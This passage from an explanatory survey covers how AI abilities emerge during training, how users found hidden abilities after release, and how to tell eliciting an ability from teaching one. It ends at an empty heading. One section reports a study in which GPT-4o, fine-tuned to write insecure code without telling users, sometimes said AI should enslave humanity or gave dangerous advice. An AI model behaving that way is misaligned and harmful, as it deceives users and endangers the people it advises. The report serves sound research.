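Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they looked for it in the saved copies by measuring how well each copy did with only those five waves kept in its output, and how much worse it did on the training examples with the waves removed. The network memorised answers during the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it relied increasingly on the waves, while its test results hardly changed. The test error dropped suddenly only after that, as the network shed its memorised answers. The cause seems to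 be weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights and so favours the general method, which needs smaller ones.

The jump was therefore sudden only in the test score, and the right measurement would have shown that it was coming. But Nanda and colleagues got their measurements by studying the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as the usual procedure. It doesn't help a developer watching for an ability that no network has yet shown. Nanda and colleagues also say that, even with the measurements, they cannot predict when the jump will come.

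The same review describes a theory by Varma and others in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one. The theory correctly predicted that a network could lose the general method again if it trained further on too little data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) were able to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminate it on arithmetic. The timing is very sensitive to the amount of data, though. On one task, when Power and colleagues had little more data than the network needed, removing another 1 per cent lengthened the wait for the general method by 40 to 50 per cent, so five such cuts would make it five to eight times as long.

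Grokking in this form probably explains few of the jumps in large language models' abilities. It depends on many passes through a small dataset, while large models see most of their text only once or a few times. But large models may still develop a method gradually, as networks that grok do, well before any score improves.

### Induction heads

Early in training, language models of many sizes go through a sudden change in their ability to learn in context, which means using earlier text in a prompt to predict what comes next. This ability also lets a model pick up a task from a few examples. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces the change to a small circuit.

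Language models contain attention heads, components that look back at earlier tokens and copy information from them. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. One head has already labelled each token with the token before it, so "Dursley" carries the label "comes after Mrs". A second head in a later layer, called the induction head, searches for that label and makes "Dursley" more likely. The induction head works for any repeated pair, even of random tokens, but it makes some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the trained models were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

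Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. The difference was below 0.15 until a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. Models with a single layer, which cannot connect the two attention heads this mechanism requires, showed no such increase.

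The researchers then changed the design so that a head could see the preceding token directly. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. When the researchers removed the induction heads from small models built only of attention heads, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They did not repeat this test on their largest models and had only about 15 saved copies of each, so the evidence for those models is that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at about the same time. A later experiment, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), confirms the link in a small model and finds that first-layer heads helped with predictions early in training but were almost irrelevant by the end.

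This turning point looks quite foreseeable. It came after a similar amount of text in models of very different sizes, so a small model could have been used to predict when it would come in a large one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a simplified network, the waiting time grows with the square of the length of the text the network reads, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long. But because the change occurs at nearly every size, it can't explain why a large model can do arithmetic that a smaller one can't.

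### Tasks that need several skills

The ability to do a task that needs several skills can arrive suddenly even if each skill arrives gradually. A model that applies each of *k* independent skills correctly with probability *q* completes the task with probability *q*<sup>*k*</sup>, just as a long answer is right only if every token is.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, tested this with a small image generator. They trained it on pictures of a large red circle and of shapes that differed from it in one property, then asked for a small blue triangle, which it had never seen. The model learned shape and size early, but colour later. At around the 20th pass through the data it began to draw blue objects that differed from its training examples in one property, and at around the 40th it suddenly began to draw the small blue triangle.

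The score multiplies the chances that shape, colour and size are each right, so some of the steepness comes from the scoring. That seems fair in this case, since an image with any one of them wrong doesn't match the request. The product also stays low until colour, the slowest skill to develop, improves.

Okawa and colleagues give a simple formula for learning over time. If the model has a probability *p* of acquiring each skill at every training step, and never forgets one, then after *t* steps it has all *n* skills with probability

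$$P=\left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

With *p* = 0.01, the numbers are:

| Training steps | Has one given skill | Has all of 3 skills | Has all of 10 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 25% | 1% |
| 200 | 87% | 65% | 24% |
| 300 | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 500 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Between steps 100 and 300, the chance of having all ten skills rises from 1 to 60 per cent. By step 100 the model already has most of the individual skills, so a developer who tested them separately would have plenty of warning. The formula also implies that harder tasks follow fairly quickly. The chance of having every skill a task needs reaches 50 per cent at step 69 for one skill, about step 269 for ten and about step 495 for a hundred.

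*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) starts from a model's loss rather than the product rule. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because writers could always have chosen another word. A tenfold increase in both parameters and training text roughly halves the rest. Arora and Goyal prove that, if every passage of text requires a random set of skills, the larger model will do at least as well on pairs of skills as the smaller one did on single skills. Another tenfold increase extends this to sets of four. If they are right, progress on combinations of skills should be fairly easy to anticipate on average.

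The number of combinations is a bigger obstacle. Ten thousand skills can form about 400 trillion sets of four. Arora and Goyal conclude that a model competent on even a tenth of such combinations must handle many that never occurred in its training text. No developer could test them all, so most will go unexamined, even though composition doesn't make any particular ability impossible to foresee.

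Newer evidence from larger models supports part of this explanation. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks combined others, such as changing "run" to "running" and then writing it in capitals. Models from different developers reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late, and they mostly learned combined tasks after the simpler tasks that made them up.

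Liu and colleagues could also use the models' internal representations of the tasks to reconstruct the learning curve of a combined task that they had left out, explaining 68 to 84 per cent of the variation on average, depending on the model. This falls short of a forecast because they obtained each task's representation only from prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the method can't be applied to a task that the model always fails. The stable order is more useful to forecasters, and it held in models of up to 13 billion parameters, far larger than the networks in most of these experiments.

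### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

If abilities arrive in jumps, one might expect the overall loss to fall in jumps too. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain why it need not. They suppose that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and has either learned each one or not. It learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the usefulness of the *k*-th skill falls in proportion to *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>, then after *n* skills the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to

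$$n^{-\alpha}.$$

Developers observe smooth curves like this one. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open language models. Under their theory, a model with ten times the parameters learns ten times as many skills, but its avoidable loss falls by only 17 per cent. A model could therefore gain a very large number of new abilities while its loss improves only modestly.

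The theory works well on an artificial dataset. Michaud and colleagues trained a network on 500 tasks. In each one, it had to determine whether the number of ones at three specific positions in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. Some tasks appeared far more often than others. The network learned each task rather abruptly, starting with the common ones, while its average loss fell smoothly.

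The result is less clear on real text. The Pythia models' loss dropped at one particular size on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on many skills at once. They concede that it might be simpler to assume smooth learning with no separate skills underneath. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of subtasks from the structure of the data, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel, which would remove much of the suddenness.

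If the quantization model is right, the training data can be used to predict when a skill will appear. Suppose a skill helps with one passage in ten million, and a network needs a thousand examples to learn it. The skill should then appear after about ten billion passages. Michaud and colleagues propose forecasting abilities this way, but a forecaster would first have to estimate how often a skill such as finding a flaw in a program helps to predict ordinary text.

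The timing also depends on details of training that the theory may get wrong. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another and the *n*-th takes time proportional to *n* under some common training algorithms. If α is 0.4, as in the artificial dataset, the hundredth skill would take about 630 times as long as the first under Michaud and colleagues' quantization model and 100 times as long under the Domino model, so a forecaster who chose the wrong model would misjudge the training time by a factor of about six.

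### Chance

The effect of luck in training is harder to remove by changing the measurement. Zhao and colleagues found that identical training runs can split into successes and failures, and they saw the same split when they trained small networks to turn English statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both a correct rule based on sentence structure and a wrong one based on word order, and only the test sentences distinguished between them. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70 per cent. Most six-layer networks trained on the same data scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

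When Zhao and colleagues retrained 80 copies of a Qwen model, the copies' losses on the training text formed a single smooth cluster, but their losses on the exam questions fell into distinct groups. A developer could therefore forecast the pretraining loss perfectly and still not know which group the next model would fall into.

Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that it is practically impossible to predict when a network will acquire an ability. He cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one starting weight by one part in ten billion can affect a network as much as redrawing all of them. This is a good reason to doubt exact predictions about a single run, but it doesn't rule out estimating the odds of success, which Zhao and colleagues found change gradually with model size.

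Rare successes can be an early warning. In the addition experiments, some networks succeeded with only three layers, or with only two attention heads per layer, though most networks that small failed. If one run in five succeeds at some small size, a laboratory that trains ten models of that size has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, compared with 20 per cent if it trains only one.

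Nobody knows how much chance matters in the largest models, because nobody trains dozens of them. In these experiments, larger models succeeded more reliably, which suggests that very large models will rarely miss common skills. But runs of the larger Qwen model also split into groups when the training mixture contained fewer exam questions, so chance may still decide whether a very large model learns something that is rare in its data.

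### When prompts lag behind the ability

A network can also gain an ability suddenly without showing it in response to ordinary requests. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue one. At first the models produced something close to one of the training classes, such as a small red circle. Then the course of learning turned sharply, and from about that point the researchers could get a small blue circle by directly altering the model's internal representations. The ordinary request began to work only after substantially more training.

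The researchers could change when the turn came by changing the training data. A stronger contrast between red and blue made the models learn colour faster, and a bigger difference in size made them learn size faster. In this setting the hidden gain was no more mysterious than the visible one, but observing it required access to the model's internals and some idea of where to intervene.

Park and colleagues' result combines the two explanations for unexpected capabilities. The ability arrived suddenly in training, as in the scale explanation, and then went unused because people were asking for it in the wrong way, as in the access explanation. Something similar happened in the grokking experiments. Before the test score jumped, Nanda and colleagues could improve a network's answers by keeping only the five waves in its output.

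Park and colleagues worked mainly with tiny pictures of simple shapes, and they hypothesize that their findings extend to other generative models. An intervention inside a model might also supply part of the ability it seems to reveal. If the hypothesis holds for large language models, testers who can only write prompts will conclude that abilities appear later in training, and at a larger scale, than they actually do. A developer could also happen to stop training and release a model after it has learned an ability but before ordinary prompts can bring it out.

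## Abilities that users found after a model's release

If ordinary prompts don't bring out one of a model's abilities, customers may well be the ones who find it after release. This has happened several times, and these cases are the main support for the access explanation.

### The access argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A trained model can have abilities that its developer never tried to bring out.
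2. People outside the company try things that its staff don't.
3. Some of these attempts succeed, and the people who made them recognise the result and tell others.

The more people who can use a model, the sooner someone will discover its unexpected abilities. This would not hold if developers usually found these abilities just as quickly themselves.

The essayist Gwern Branwen gave the best-known defence of the idea that models have abilities nobody has tried. "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," he told users of GPT-3 in July 2020, in a post quoted in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion on the website MetaFilter. By sampling, he meant having the model write an answer. He added that when GPT-3 failed, he nearly always found a prompt and settings that worked. He later wrote that better prompts lift GPT-3 above 70 per cent on Word in Context, the test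 on which OpenAI's researchers had found it no better than guessing. If that is right, better prompts can raise scores on the test above chance, as PaLM's greater scale also did.

Failures are still some evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if the tester can see the probabilities behind the answers. Branwen gave GPT-3 more and more examples of a task with two possible answers, 0 and 1, but the model kept giving both almost exactly equal probability. The examples were clearly not helping, though another kind of prompt might have.

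Even within a small team, success can depend heavily on who writes the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to write worked examples that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors failed despite their best efforts, but a third wrote a prompt that got the model to do the task perfectly.

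People can also miss a capability when their test marks correct answers as wrong. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) asked a model with 137 billion parameters to trace short computer programs line by line, and at first it scored roughly zero. The model was writing its final value under a different variable name from the one the marking rule looked for. When the researchers accepted the name the model used, it got 26.5 per cent of the programs right, compared with 11 per cent when it had to state the result directly.

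### How GPT-3's users got it to show its working

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and in June began letting selected people send it prompts through its API, an online service. Others used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose paid version ran on a modified GPT-3. In its own tests, OpenAI had asked the model to answer arithmetic problems straight away, and the model got most simple multiplications wrong.

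In July, users of both services got around this by writing a fictional dialogue in which a character solved the problem step by step, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, Branwen's short history of the technique. The Twitter user KaryoKleptid posted such dialogues from AI Dungeon, including some in which GPT-3 checked possible answers one after another.

Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* is one of the fullest records of a user finding an ability in a released model. He asked GPT-3 how to add up a list of numbers by repeating a simple operation. Its first explanation was muddled, and he had to ask many more questions to get a workable plan. He then ran two copies of the model, one to take the next number off the list and the other to keep a running total. Given 9, 3, 4 and 5, they produced totals of 9, 12, 16 and 21.

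GPT-3 did less well on larger sums. It gave 483 as the sum of 455 and 38, which is ten too low. After Robertson pointed out the missing carry, it got two similar sums right but then gave 1241 as the sum of 115 and 23.

This is decent evidence that GPT-3 could do small steps well enough to chain them together, but weaker evidence that it could plan a calculation, because Robertson did much of the planning. One commenter thought people would share the examples in which the human's work was hardest to see, but saw only a little of this in Robertson's post. Two others had trouble getting similar results from AI Dungeon. Robertson told one of them that the problem might be giving up too quickly, and admitted that he had almost quit several times himself.

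Researchers took much longer to write the technique up. In February 2021, seven months after the discovery, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) credited Robertson and KaryoKleptid and noted that users were sharing successful techniques mainly on blogs and social media. Nye and colleagues introduced the "scratchpad", a space for intermediate results, in late 2021. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues introduced the lasting name "chain of thought" for the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. Bowman dates the discovery to "several months" after GPT-3's wide release. That is later than the users' discovery, which came about a month after the API opened, and earlier than the scratchpad and chain-of-thought papers, which came roughly a year and a half after it opened.

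The technique works because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it answers immediately, it must do the whole calculation in the few passes that produce the answer, however many steps the problem needs. Writing out its working gives it more passes for each step and lets it use the earlier results in the text. Branwen suspects that GPT-3 didn't do this unprompted because people rarely write that way, so its training text contained few examples.

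Wei and colleagues checked this account by varying the worked examples in the prompt. They tested LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, on a set of maths word problems called GSM8K:

| What the model wrote | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 6.5% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1% |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3% |

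Writing dots before the answer gave the model extra passes but no intermediate results to read, and it didn't help. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, so chain-of-thought prompting does more than remind the model of relevant facts.

### The same model, and a smaller one

OpenAI did not retrain GPT-3 between June and July 2020. Users changed only their prompts while the model stayed fixed, so the ability counts as latent. AI Dungeon's version had some extra training on adventure stories, but API users got the same effect without that training.

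Model size has an equally clear effect when the search stays the same. Wei and colleagues gave the same worked examples to models of different sizes. The score of OpenAI's largest model on GSM8K rose from 15.6 to 46.9 per cent, while that of a model with about 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0 to 2.4 per cent. The smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Wei and colleagues used later models that OpenAI had probably trained to follow instructions, so these figures don't measure what the 2020 model could do. But small versions of LaMDA also got worse when they wrote out their reasoning, and the largest got better.

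Some other prompt might still have worked on the small models, and fine-tuning did. Nye and colleagues trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums with the working written out, and above a certain size the models learned to add numbers of up to eight digits. Models of the same sizes trained only on sums and answers never did. Training on that many examples is closer to teaching an ability than to eliciting one, so the result doesn't show that the small models had the ability all along. Most likely, step-by-step reasoning appeared as models got larger, and OpenAI's prompts failed to bring it out.

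### Chess

Users discovered that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a later OpenAI model, could play chess within hours of getting access to it. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, dates its release to Monday 18 September 2023. He writes that until that week, a machine-learning model had to be designed for games to play chess well. Late that day, Grant Slatton announced on Twitter that the new model played at about 1800 Elo, the rating of a strong club player. It beat the chess program Stockfish at a setting rated 1700, lost respectably at one rated 2000, and made no illegal moves. Another user repeated the result within four hours.

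Slatton had previously reported that GPT models could not play chess. He had given GPT-4 long prompts describing the board, and it lost badly to an engine that looks only one move ahead. After the new model played successfully by simply continuing a list of moves, he concluded that the problem was with the chat models.

*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, an online post, had already argued that ChatGPT could play at around 1000 Elo with the right prompt, although it was famous for making illegal moves. According to a note added later, the post understates ChatGPT's abilities, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays at 1800 to 2000 Elo. But that is a different model, so its rating can't show what the earlier one was capable of.

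The evidence for the chess ability is strong because anyone with an account could play against the model, though one player found its strength very uneven. In 2024 the blogger Dynomight tried 13 language models against Stockfish's easiest setting and found gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct far better than the rest. In later experiments, other models improved a lot when the prompt included three examples and had them repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next one, so some of the gap came from how the models were prompted.

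It is less clear that chess surprised OpenAI. In December 2023 its researchers disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher, so someone had evidently selected them. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on a similar collection, its rating was about what one would expect from a model that imitated those players well. As with Bengali, the public may have been surprised only because it didn't know what was in the training data.

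### Photographs and authors

OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 16 April 2025. Within days people were giving it holiday photos and street scenes and asking where they were taken. Sam Patterson, an expert player of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street images, lost a match to o3. He had put false coordinates in some of the image files, but o3 still found the right places, so it was probably using the scenery. The blogger Scott Alexander tested the model on five photographs he had chosen because they contained few clues. It located some of them strikingly well and missed others.

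Both trials were tiny, and the ability wasn't new. OpenAI had discussed it in September 2023 in its safety report on the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. In most cases, that model could at best name the city. When the news site TechCrunch compared o3 with the older GPT-4o, the older model usually reached the same correct answer. In April 2025, users mainly noticed how good such models had become, and perhaps how unnerving it was to watch one zoom in on a shop sign.

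Claims that models can identify authors from their prose are harder to assess. In 2020 GPT-3 could imitate Branwen's essays when given little more than his name, and recognising a style may not be very different from producing it. In October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, Staab and colleagues reported in *Beyond Memorization* that the model could infer a Reddit user's location, income or sex from ordinary comments. Its first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) found in *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* that language models could often pick a text's author from 10 or 20 candidates without training for the task.

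Naming an author without a list of candidates is much harder, and the evidence that models can do it is mostly anecdotal. Some bloggers say that a chatbot recognised them from an unpublished draft. These bloggers have a lot of writing online and well-known favourite subjects, and anyone the chatbot failed to recognise had little reason to post about it. A fair test would use new writing by both famous and obscure authors and count wrong names as well as right ones.

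### An unexpected tendency in GPT-4o

Outsiders have also discovered surprising behaviour that isn't a capability. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming, and it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity, or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class.

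The paper came out nine months after GPT-4o's release and six months after OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune it. The researchers found the effect by accident while studying something else. The evidence is better than for most of the other cases because the experiment had good controls and other teams, including one at OpenAI, later found the effect in more models.

The researchers found that GPT-4o tended to produce hostile text unasked after fine-tuning. This was not a new ability, since the model could already write such text. The tendency may not have been present in the model that OpenAI released, because fine-tuning changed its weights. The case still extends the argument about access, because a developer can be wrong about how its model will respond to further training, and outsiders can find that out only if they are able to train it.

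### What the record leaves out

A list of discoveries by outsiders is a poor guide to how often outsiders, rather than company staff, find unexpected abilities first. Bowman describes few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples, as another surprise, which people appear to have discovered only after GPT-3 had finished training. But OpenAI's own staff made that discovery and put it in the title of the paper announcing the model, so the public first learned of it as a feature of the model. A company that finds a dangerous ability may not publish it. People outside the companies therefore can't say what share of unexpected abilities company staff find first.

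Some claimed abilities did not hold up when others checked them. In June 2023, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* reported that GPT-4 could get a perfect score on a test drawn from MIT's courses. Three MIT students went through the published questions and found that some were impossible to solve with the information given. Some prompts contained near copies of the question with the answer attached. The procedure also used GPT-4 to grade answers against the official solution, and kept trying new prompts until GPT-4 marked an answer as correct.

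AI Dungeon led people both to overestimate and to underestimate GPT-3's abilities. Players could undo a bad reply with one click, which left no trace of it in the transcript. The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis used the game to look for questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer, but when Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them.

Careful outsiders can also overstate what the developer missed. Reynolds and McDonell got better French-to-English translations from GPT-3 with a prompt that had only the names of the two languages and a colon than with ten examples in OpenAI's format. On the larger of the two models they tried, the BLEU score was 33.3 with the simple prompt and 27.9 with the ten examples. They concluded that OpenAI had significantly underestimated what GPT-3 could do without examples, which seems right. But OpenAI had already reported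 a score of 38.3 for a model of about that size with 64 examples, so the new prompt didn't show that GPT-3 could translate better than OpenAI already knew.

The hardest part to establish is whether public access leads people to discover unexpected abilities sooner, because nobody can test what would have happened in 2020 without AI Dungeon. Google provides a rough comparison. Nye and colleagues and Wei and colleagues did their work there, largely on models the public couldn't use, and published 16 and 18 months after GPT-3's users had found the technique. Those gaps may understate the effect of public access, because the technique was circulating online the whole time and could have reached the Google researchers, or overstate it, because Google might not have had a model large enough to benefit from the technique in July 2020.

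## How much more can be drawn from a model already trained

GPT-3's users wrote short dialogues to make it show its working, but five words were enough. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", gave no worked examples, and then asked for the result. They used a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its score rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K.

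The exact wording mattered a good deal, as some of their other attempts on MultiArith show:

| Words at the start of the answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 72.2% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

Reynolds and McDonell published the phrase about splitting the problem into steps in 2021 but did not measure its effect. A tester who tried only "Let's think" would have underestimated the model's score by 21 points.

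The phrase helped only on some tasks. It made little difference on two sets of arithmetic problems that don't need several steps, and the score on one set of common-sense questions fell from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent. Like the worked examples that Wei and colleagues used, it did little for small models. Without it, scores stayed nearly flat as models grew. A flat curve of score against scale can therefore come from the prompt, even when the larger models are more capable.

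### Gains measured in training compute

It is hard to say whether 30 extra points on a maths test are worth more than 10 extra points on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into a common unit. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the help of some technique. Let *C*′ be the compute needed to train a model of the same family that reaches that score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is then

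$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}.$$

A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as five times the training compute would have.

The paper sorts the techniques into five kinds. Developers can give a model tools, such as a web browser, or improve its prompts. They can add scaffolding, software that breaks a job into parts and passes information between several calls to the model. They can also have the model produce many solutions and choose among them, or prepare better data for fine-tuning.

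Davidson and colleagues base one of their calculations on the results of GPT-3 models on GSM8K. A model with about 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a copy of it, fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions, picked one. Together, the two small models beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on the same problems but gave a single answer. OpenAI had trained both sizes on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at 26. Because the small models did better, the gain is equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

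Often no such pair of models exists, and they have to interpolate. In another study of maths problems, a model with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher. Checking each step of a solution, instead of only the final answer, added 8 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, those 8 points are worth

$$200^{8/20}\approx 8.$$

The table gives one example of each kind:

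| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator and search engine | Over 20 on facts and maths, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompts | Chain of thought | About 9 on some tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, which tests and revises its own programs | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
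| Choosing solutions | The GSM8K checker | Over 26 | 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Data | Orca, a small model trained on larger models' explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. The extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent of what the original run cost.

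Davidson and colleagues took their figures from the papers that introduced the techniques and ran no experiments of their own. Researchers introducing a technique had some reason to pick tests on which it did well. For chain of thought, Davidson and colleagues compared PaLM models of different sizes, but Google had trained the largest one on too little text for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it is and chain-of-thought prompting look more useful. They got smaller gains with newer models.

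The measure is also unreliable when extra compute hardly improves a score, because even a small improvement then seems equivalent to a huge increase in training compute. For one model fine-tuned on scientific papers and using a majority vote among its answers, the logarithmic rule gives a gain of 1.2 million on a hard maths benchmark. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. One also can't multiply the gains of several techniques, since they probably overlap. "More than fivefold" is believable as a typical gain for one technique on a test that suits it, but it doesn't mean that the whole model has become equivalent to one trained with five times the compute.

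### Where elicitation ends and teaching begins

Some of these gains came from outside the model. Orca learned from explanations that GPT-4 had written, so its training may have added knowledge it lacked. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with a limited budget of attempts, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours in that set more reliable, while teaching, which the paper calls capability creation, adds behaviours to it.

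Like any claim about a capability, the definition has to limit the number of attempts, or nearly everything would count as elicitation. But it provides no way to find out what was in the set, and each practical test has awkward cases.

The simplest test of whether a model already had an ability is whether it improved without any change to its weights, but this test can be wrong in both directions. A prompt can contain a textbook, and a calculator does arithmetic that the model may be unable to do. In those cases the ability belongs to the model together with the book or calculator. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a study presented at the NeurIPS conference, trained only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters and recovered up to half the improvement from full fine-tuning. The weights did change, but so few parameters can hardly store a new skill.

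Another test is how much training the improvement took. Compute alone is a poor guide, because Orca learned from larger models using only 2.5 per cent of the compute of its original training. The number of examples is a somewhat better guide. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports significantly better scores in mathematics after training on a single problem, which looks like elicitation because one problem adds almost no knowledge. Yet one example can also teach a great deal, for instance by revealing the key to a code.

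Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, therefore count information instead of examples. Let ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> be the model's loss on example *i* just before it trains on that example, and let *L* be the finished model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length is

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-L).$$

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. At first it can only guess, so its loss is one bit per question, and training lowers this to 0.1. If the loss drops to 0.1 after ten examples, the model has absorbed at most 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. If the loss falls evenly over all 1,000, the model has absorbed about 450 bits. The scores before and after training are the same in both cases, but the first case looks like elicitation and the second like teaching.

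*Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to real models, finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance. But the measure depends on the training method, because slower learning produces a larger total, and the definition doesn't specify the number of bits at which teaching starts.

### Whether the base model ever succeeds

The most common test is to let the base model try each problem many times. If it sometimes solves a problem, later training has only made it succeed more often. Researchers report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems in a benchmark.

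In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, the method behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. With one attempt at each problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On a test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

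A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A base model solves half the problems in a test with probability 0.1 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.02. Training raises the 0.1 to 0.8 and lowers the 0.02 to zero. Pass@1 rises from 6 to 40 per cent, while pass@256 drops from nearly 100 to 50 per cent. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems.

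Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. They saw the same pattern in programming, where it is close to impossible to guess a program that passes every test. They also found that a base model gave high probability to solutions written by its trained version, though they checked this on only two problems.

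*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports them with a smaller experiment. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

The mathematics of this kind of training helps explain why elicitation can look like a new ability. Developers often penalise the model for moving away from the base model. Li and Liu show that the best the model can then do is to multiply the probability of each answer *y* by a factor that depends on its reward *R*:

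$$q(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the base model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, training multiplies the odds of success by *e*<sup>1/β</sup>, or about 1,100 when 1/β = 7. A model that succeeded once in a thousand attempts would then succeed about half the time, which would look like a new ability to anyone who had tried it only a few times before. But if it had succeeded once in a billion attempts, it would still succeed only about once in a million. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because when Yue and colleagues left it out of one long run, pass@256 still fell as pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent.

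### Evidence that training can add abilities

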